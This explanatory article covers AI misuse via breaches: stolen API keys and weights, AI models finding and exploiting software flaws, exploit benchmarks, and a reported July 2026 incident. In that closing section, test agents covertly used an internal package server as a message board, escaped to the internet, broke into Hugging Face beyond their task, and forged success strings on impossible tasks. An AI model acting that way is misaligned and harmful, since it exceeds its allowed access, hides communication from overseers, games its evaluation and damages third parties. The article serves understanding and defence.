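# Cybersecurity breaches as a route to AI misuse: AI that exploits software flaws, and stolen access to powerful models

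## What counts as a breach that leads to AI misuse

Cybersecurity breaches and AI misuse are now connected in two ways. People use AI models to find software flaws and break into computers, and people who break into computers steal access to AI models. Attackers can then use an AI account stolen in one break-in to do much of the work of the next.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a breach that led to AI misuse. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, broke into companies and stole their AI access keys. They used AI through one of the keys to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and got into a French retail chain. The AI requests ran on the account of the key's owner, who had nothing to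 do with the attacks.

### Security and AI terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets people do things they should not be able to. Anthropic describes a vulnerability in WordPress, a program that runs websites, that let a stranger become a site's administrator without a valid login. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The attacker in the WordPress case developed an exploit with Claude's help, and it worked on at least four sites.

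A patch is a fix that a software maker releases, such as a security update that a phone installs overnight. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists. The WordPress flaw was probably a zero-day, since Anthropic calls it previously undocumented. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. If a firewall's maker publishes a patch on Monday, every firewall still without it on Tuesday has an n-day, and attackers can study the patch to find the vulnerability.

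Many intruders don't need a software flaw because they have a credential, which is anything that proves to a computer that its holder is allowed in. Examples include a password and the session token that keeps a user logged in to a website. An API key is a credential for programs, a secret string that lets them use a paid AI service on the key owner's account. For instance, a shop's customer-service chatbot sends the shop's key with every question it passes to the model.

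A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its maker. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell the models' answers. Anyone may download the weights of open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

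An agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent told to find the customer records on a network explores the network, writes a script and runs it. If the script fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring that limit what users can do with a model. When a hacking group based in China tried to get forbidden tools from Google's model Gemini, the model did not comply and Google disabled the group's accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Some makers add vetted access, releasing a model, or a less restricted form of it, only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. A bank might get a model this way to test its own defences.

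### The two links

AI is the means of a breach when a person uses a model to do some of the work of getting into a system, moving through it or taking things from it, even if the model does not find a vulnerability. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks in early 2026. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls' software. The owners had left the management interfaces open to the internet with weak passwords, and AI helped an attacker of modest skill take advantage of this on a large scale.

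The definition does not require the AI to act autonomously either. Anthropic's cases range from people who asked Claude for help with code to groups of agents that worked on several victims at once for days, and a human directed every step in some of the most serious compromises. The use of AI in an attack also does not prove that the attacker needed it. That depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed state-backed hackers from four countries who used AI in their operations, but reported no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, the group described a shift toward "industrial-scale" use.

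A breach gives intruders access to AI when they obtain the means to run a model: a key, a logged-in session, the weights, or computers to run a model on. According to Anthropic, a criminal who gets AI credentials can resell them, use them to run their own work at someone else's expense, and make that work look like the owner's.

A breach can give someone access to AI, and AI can help someone carry out a breach, but either can happen without the other. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to look for flaws in security products, and it does not mention any stolen keys. A thief may also sell a company's AI key to someone who wants cheap help with homework, in which case no further breach follows.

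The two links form a loop when attackers use stolen access to steal more. Amazon found a nearly pure example, reported in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. For about a month from October 3, attackers ran agents that searched the internet for poorly protected AI applications, took the API keys inside, checked that the keys worked and added them to a pool. The pooled keys paid for the model that ran the agents. Amazon knows this because the agents mistakenly sent their working notes to decoy servers it had set up to look like AI services. The notes are good evidence of how the loop worked but weaker evidence of the number of victims, since not every target named in them was necessarily breached.

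### What a thief can end up with

The control a developer keeps over a model after a theft depends on whether the thief has access to an account, the model's weights, or an imitation of the model.

A thief with someone else's key or login sends requests to the maker's servers just as the owner would. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model", the kind of AI that Claude and Gemini are. The maker's safeguards still apply, but they may fail. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool on sale that runs on stolen keys and sidesteps the AI companies' safety training. The maker still logs every request, but under the owner's name. One attacker in Anthropic's report rotated among stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The owner or the maker can cancel a stolen key at any moment.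 Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited use of the best models for about $60 a month, has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and revoked their keys.

A thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the maker. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model, and also needs its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. Running a model costs very little compared with making one. RAND estimated that running the models of early 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reportedly cost $78 million. The maker's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers,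 so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but the thief can remove them, as members of criminal forums already do with open-weight models.

Developers can imitate a model through distillation, in which they collect many answers from that "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. It becomes illicit distillation when they collect answers in bulk from another company's model without permission. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to the student. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the claim is plausible at least for filters and monitoring, because these run on Anthropic's systems and the student runs elsewhere.

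An imitation is the product of a breach only if its makers got the answers through stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines the practice as imitating a model through legitimate access, which may break the terms of service but involves no break-in. Anthropic writes that fraud typically makes it possible, through fake accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. In October 2026, intruders reached the AI credentials that users had stored with OpenCode, a coding tool, and ran up charges of hundreds of dollars or more on some accounts. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode called this a large-scale distillation attack. If OpenCode is right, the intruders used other people's accounts to build a model of their own.

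| What the thief has | Maker's safeguards | Maker's logs | Maker's power to cut off access | Hardware the thief needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of someone else's account | Still apply, at the level set for that account | Complete, but under the owner's name | Yes, once somebody notices | None beyond an ordinary computer |
| The weights | Filters and monitoring gone; trained refusals removable | None | None | Enough to run the full model |
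| An imitation | Do not transfer, according to Anthropic | Cover the collecting of answers, not the later use of the student | Only while the thief is still collecting | Enough to train the student and run it |

Intruders can also steal computing power. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Google observed suspected activity by an allegedly China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the requests. Another attacker found an exposed access token and used it to start up high-performance processors at the victim's expense. Neither attacker stole a model. Open-weight models can be downloaded, so the main thing an attacker still lacks is the computing power to run them.

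### Where the subject ends

Much AI misuse involves no breach. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had Claude write and rewrite their articles, and it mentioned no break-in when describing the case. But when a customer uses a paid AI account to break into somebody's network, AI is the means of a breach, even though nobody stole the account.

Fraud against AI companies is a borderline case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarises an investigation of resellers of AI access who get their discounts by abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, or sometimes using stolen credit cards. Opening an account with a false name or a stolen card is fraud but not stolen access, because the account is the reseller's own. Using the chatbots is closer to stolen access, because the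 requests go through an account that belongs to the company behind the bot.

Theft of data from an AI company counts only if it helps someone run a model. Theft of a payroll file, for example, is an ordinary data breach. But it can take a while to find out whether stolen data helps in this way. Hackers stole data from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training, which revealed some of Anthropic's past practices. According to Fortune (2026), a different group later used that knowledge to work out where Anthropic kept a restricted model.

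The subject also leaves out break-ins with no human attacker. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes one such episode, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Nobody was misusing those models, but such accidents are relevant here as evidence of what a model can do to real defences if somebody uses it to attack them.

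### Two borderline cases

A student might buy cheap access to a frontier model from a website without knowing that it relies on a stolen key. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied similar services, which it calls shadow APIs. These middlemen use their own credentials to sell access to well-known models and do not say where the access comes from. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The model makers' terms forbid reselling keys, but Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, because many researchers live in countries where the makers will not sell access. They also do not claim that the keys were stolen. A low price can suggest that they were. Google's researchers think that Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs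 $100 to $250 a month.

If the key is stolen, so is the access, whatever the student believes. The key's owner pays for the student's requests and appears in the logs as their author. Whether the student has also misused AI depends on what the student asks for. The student may not even have reached the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues checked whether 24 connections from three of the services used the advertised model, and about 46 per cent failed. One group in Anthropic's report sold "Claude" that was really another model, and its software stole the customers' own credentials, which makes those customers victims.

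The other case is a contractor who shares a login. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model is good at exploiting vulnerabilities, which is reportedly why the company restricted it (Tom's Hardware). Members of a private online forum were using it the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and saw no sign that its own systems were affected.

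The login was genuine, and none of these reports describes a flaw in the software. It was still a breach that obtained AI, because vetted access gives permission only to people the maker has checked, and a contractor cannot transfer that permission by sharing a password. If the contractor had lent the login to a colleague whom Anthropic had also approved, that would have broken a rule without letting any outsider in. It is less clear whether misuse followed. The group reportedly avoided hacking and gave the model simple tasks. They had the use of an account, which Anthropic could in principle have shut off at any time, but according to Fortune they had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when the story came out.

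## How AI systems find and exploit software flaws

An AI model looks for vulnerabilities much as a human researcher does. It reads a program, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. An agent can repeat this thousands of times. Since early 2026, the best models have also turned many of the flaws they find into working exploits.

### The working loop

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-phase search for software flaws, which the researchers used on operating systems, device software and web applications. The agent first identifies the program's parts and where outside data enters. It then picks the parts and the kinds of flaw worth examining. Next it makes a specific guess, for instance that the program copies incoming data without checking whether it fits, and writes an input that should trigger the flaw.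 Then it runs the program on that input. If the program crashes or leaks data, the guess was probably right, and if nothing happens, the agent drops or refines the guess. In the last phase, people or agents report the confirmed vulnerability, patch it, or combine it with others.

Some of the flaws are easy to see once somebody looks at the right line. In XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, a programmer wrote in a comment that the code should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough. The check below the comment had the comparison backwards, so the system reused blocks that were too small and wrote past their end. Apple shipped this flaw in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

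Anthropic's researchers used a simple setup to test Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that the company announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. The model had already rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A final copy read the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

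About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Running the program is important because language models also write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. A checking tool can detect when a running program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports of memory errors like these from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. Reports of logic flaws are harder to check because the program runs smoothly but breaks its own rules, as when a login page lets in somebody without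 a password, and the tool doesn't detect this.

### What older tools miss

For decades, security researchers have automated the search for software flaws, mostly with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers are inexpensive to run and have found many flaws, but they do badly when a crash depends on a rare combination of events.

Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that appeared only when two parts of the networking code ran at almost exactly the same moment. It survived for over four years, although Google has fuzzed the kernel continuously since 2016. A typical fuzzer prioritizes inputs that reach new code, and in this case no input did so until the two parts actually collided. An AI agent can read both parts, see that they touch the same data, and direct a fuzzer at them, so here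 AI made the older tool more useful rather than replacing it.

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much of the internet uses to process video. The flaw appears only when a video splits a single frame into far more pieces than any ordinary video does. Fuzzers and human reviewers had both missed it, even though researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

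Logic flaws are the largest gap for fuzzers that look for crashes, because these flaws don't cause any. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic flaws and Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Given only the source code, the model found 11 of the flaws by reviewing the code as an agent and none by steering a fuzzer. When the researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to obey, it found 20 by code review and one by fuzzing. Most of the difficulty in code review was therefore in working out the rule.

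Programs that write exploits automatically also existed before language models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that these earlier programs often worked only for particular kinds of flaw, or only with some of the target's defences switched off.

### Why finding a flaw is not yet a break-in

Attackers usually want to control a computer, not just crash it. To do that with a memory flaw, an attacker has to gain control over what the flaw writes to memory, learn where things are stored there, and make the program run the attacker's own code. Modern software has protections against each step. For example, operating systems place code at random addresses so that an attacker doesn't know what to overwrite, and browsers run web pages in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong.

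Attackers chain vulnerabilities because flaws that are of little use alone can work together. One flaw may reveal where the code is, and another may let the attacker write to that location. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a Linux machine.

Models can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code in web pages, but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic found a similar gap in a later model, Claude Opus 5, which had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting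 them.

Bajaj and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to develop an exploit for their Linux flaw. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help, but then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections. A human expert saw that an unrelated part of the networking code could help, and after that the agent finished most of the exploit with some further advice. The human help took only a small number of hours.

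An exploit that works in a test may not work against a real product. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, points out that the vulnerable code may not run in the product as people install it, or that nothing an outsider sends may reach that code.

Taking over a whole network requires other abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. The attacker has to find the machines, get into one, look for passwords and documents, and use them to reach the next, often over many hours. Some of these steps don't require a software flaw, as with the weakly protected firewalls in the AWS case. Because attacks require different abilities, no single score measures how dangerous a model is, and researchers have built separate tests for them.

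### Tests that supply the vulnerability

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of 15 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities (n-days) when given a public description of each, and 7 per cent without the descriptions. This early result is still cited, but later tests are far larger and use much harder targets.

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tests AI agents on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret string that only unauthorised code could read, and an AI judge must conclude from the record of the attempt that the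 agent used the intended flaw.

Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the software's standard protections off, then repeated the solved tasks with them on.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Of these, solved with protections on | Secret retrieved through any flaw, protections off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
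| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Two models did far better than the rest, though standard protections stopped most of their exploits too. The last column shows that GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 times through a flaw other than the one it had been given. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally an agent gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for another.

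In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used a smaller set of 41 vulnerabilities in V8 and left every protection on. They also gave the model the patch, which shows where the flaw is. Their scoring follows the stages of an exploit: reach the faulty code, make it misbehave, gain some control inside V8's sandbox, escape the sandbox, and run the attacker's chosen code. Each model had three tries at each vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per try, and programs checked the results without an AI judge.

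Opus 4.7, then on general release, reached the faulty code in all 41 cases, triggered the flaw in 24 and gained some control inside the sandbox in 12, but never got out of it. Mythos Preview triggered the flaw in 37 cases, got out of the sandbox in 21 and ran its own code in 18. GPT-5.5 ran its own code in one case, and only when used with OpenAI's coding tool. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, far less than the $10,000 that Google offers for the first working exploit of each of these flaws.

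The public exploits for one flaw depended on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that nearly always worked. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan the model used, but dismissed it as too complex.

Both tests are becoming outdated. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, the model essentially saturated ExploitBench and solved 341 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for Mythos Preview seven months earlier. The ExploitGym comparison is rough because the number of tasks differed by 29, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

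Exploits for recently patched software are the most immediately useful to criminals. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built eight exploits from 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, and eight more from 18 Firefox patches.

### Tests that supply only a target

Real attackers rarely receive a description of the flaw. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, the model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted vulnerability, and a goal such as running code on it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 34. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully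 hardened targets.

Along the way, Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox, which makes this one less serious.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems can attack websites and company networks. It has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight imitation company networks with a total of 156 machines. At the hardest level, the agent starts with only a web address or the address of one machine. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, completing 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks.

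Liu and colleagues put defences into some of the networks, including honeypots, which are decoy machines meant only to catch intruders. The agents changed their attacks to get past some defences, but they also entered honeypots, left signs that could alert defenders, missed hidden pages, and often failed on a second run at tasks they had completed on the first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. This finding applies to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

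The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated corporate networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took over a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. That made it the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. By July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites the institute's estimate that this would take human experts several working days.

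In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster rate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen of these tests into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models level, but several tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The index mostly measures exploitation, so it is weak evidence of how fast models are improving at finding flaws.

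### What Mythos Preview found in real software

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and every major web browser. In one browser, it chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In FreeBSD, an operating system that some servers use, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine, with no help from the researchers after their first request. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

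Anthropic also reported thousands more high-severity or critical vulnerabilities, but it could not describe most of them because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the announcement on trust. To make this easier, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its unpublished reports, so that it could later prove it had written them by April. It also paid outside experts to check 198 of the reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

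The model could not exploit every flaw it found. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It also could not exploit a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates one cloud customer's programs from another's. When it tried roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, it gained full control in ten cases, compared with none for Opus 4.6.

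AISLE, a security start-up, is among the critics of Anthropic's announcement. It claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. If so, much of the ability to find flaws was already cheap and public. But AISLE knew which flaws it was looking for, and recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one among thousands of files. AISLE's result also doesn't show whether these models can exploit the flaws.

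The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that security researchers have examined very heavily, gave the model a harder test. It found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI scanners were already good and had left little to find. Work by Bajaj and colleagues, who used Opus 4.6 and other methods to find around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel, supports that reading.

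Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that came to light in the products of 21 notable organisations, and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had just offered defenders up to $100 million of free model use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a more hostile critique, objects that the Firefox test used the browser's JavaScript engine without its sandbox, and flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. Both points are correct, so the 181 exploits would not have taken over a real user's browser by themselves. But neither point explains why Opus 4.6 produced only two exploits in the same kind of test.

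The FreeBSD exploit has a similar weakness as evidence. Bajaj and colleagues note that FreeBSD lacks some of the protections that Linux has, so an exploit needs little beyond the flaw. Stronger evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test designed by academics, in which Mythos Preview succeeded 18 times with the protections on. Overall, the evidence for a large advance in exploitation is very good. It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, although Epoch AI thinks that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

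Newer models have probably improved at finding flaws too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 on Firefox.

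### How far to trust the scores

Several features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run company. Switching off security protections has the clearest effect. When the researchers behind ExploitGym turned the protections back on, Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 120. These figures may slightly understate what the models can do, because the researchers repeated only the tasks that each model had already solved.

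Models also do better when they are told where to look. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more hints, its success rate on web applications rose from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give such help from the start, so they are a good test of attacks on unpatched software, where the flaw is already public, but a poor test of finding zero-days.

The tests mostly lack defenders. According to a passage from AISI's paper, quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News thread on *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, nobody was watching the simulated networks. The security software raised alerts but was not set up to block anything, and alerts did not lower a model's score. A model that sets off alerts while taking over such a network might be stopped within an hour at a bank, but it might succeed at a small firm where nobody reads them.

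Some of the answers may have been in the training data. In the experiment with 21 logic flaws, the researchers also asked each model about the flaws without showing it any code. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten flaws published up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 published afterwards. This strongly suggests that the models remembered the older flaws, which should lower confidence in any score based on old vulnerabilities, including the 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2. But memory can't explain all of the results. When given the code, Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine flaws that no model had recognised, while Opus 4.5 found one. Zero-days are safer evidence, since a model can't remember a flaw that nobody had published.

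Refusals lower the scores because ExploitGym counts them as failures, but GPT-5.4 refused only 36 times, on 4 per cent of the tasks. Giving up probably lowers the scores more. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often concluded early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped, which may be why Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6.

A short time limit can understate what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its successful exploits in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. Each model also had only one attempt at each task, whereas an attacker can try as often as the budget allows. Across all models and both time limits, at least one attempt succeeded on 239 tasks.

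Many of the tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code, even with protections off. If the true figure is 65 per cent, Mythos Preview solved about 27 per cent of the solvable tasks, compared with 17 per cent of all tasks. The rule that a model must use the intended flaw lowers its score by another 69 tasks. That rule makes sense for comparing models, but a real attacker can break in through any flaw that works.

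Refusals and filters can hide a model's abilities from outside testers. Wang and colleagues had permission to test with the companies' filters off. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, found that it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A low score on such a test shows that the filters worked on those prompts, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

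These errors do not cancel out, because they matter for different attackers and victims. The published scores are too high for a criminal with an hour to attack a well-defended network. A patient group with money, several models and a list of companies that have not installed last month's patches could do better than the scores indicate. Real defences also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an ExploitGym run.

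## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, the test in which a model must turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. Without instructions from any person to do so, about 700 of the agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which had no role in the test.

The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The other, which did about 95 per cent of the work, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

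### Warning signs

The agents had no direct access to the internet. They could install software packages only through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own network. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By May 26, some agents had also used it to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's later technical report. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time.

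On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. They used that control until July 4, when their traffic made the program unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board. By July 8, agents had exploited other flaws in Artifactory to get back onto the internet.

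### From leaked credentials to whole clusters

On July 10, an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts could upload data, then posted the credentials on a new message board for the other agents.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of these servers to reveal credentials for the company's internal systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them got a server to run its commands, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers, which run the live site.

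They then used credentials from those servers to get further into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access, or control of the underlying machines, in several clusters (groups of machines managed as one). By July 13, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had taken credentials for its databases, private network and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also proposed a change to the company's source code, which never reached the live site.

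Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a passage from its investigation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The article also quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

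The damage to customers seems to have been small. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. But OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another test of hacking ability.

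### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation, on July 21, was that the models were trying to steal the test's answers. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents were mostly pursuing a different goal.

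Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to generate the secret string that proves success on any task.

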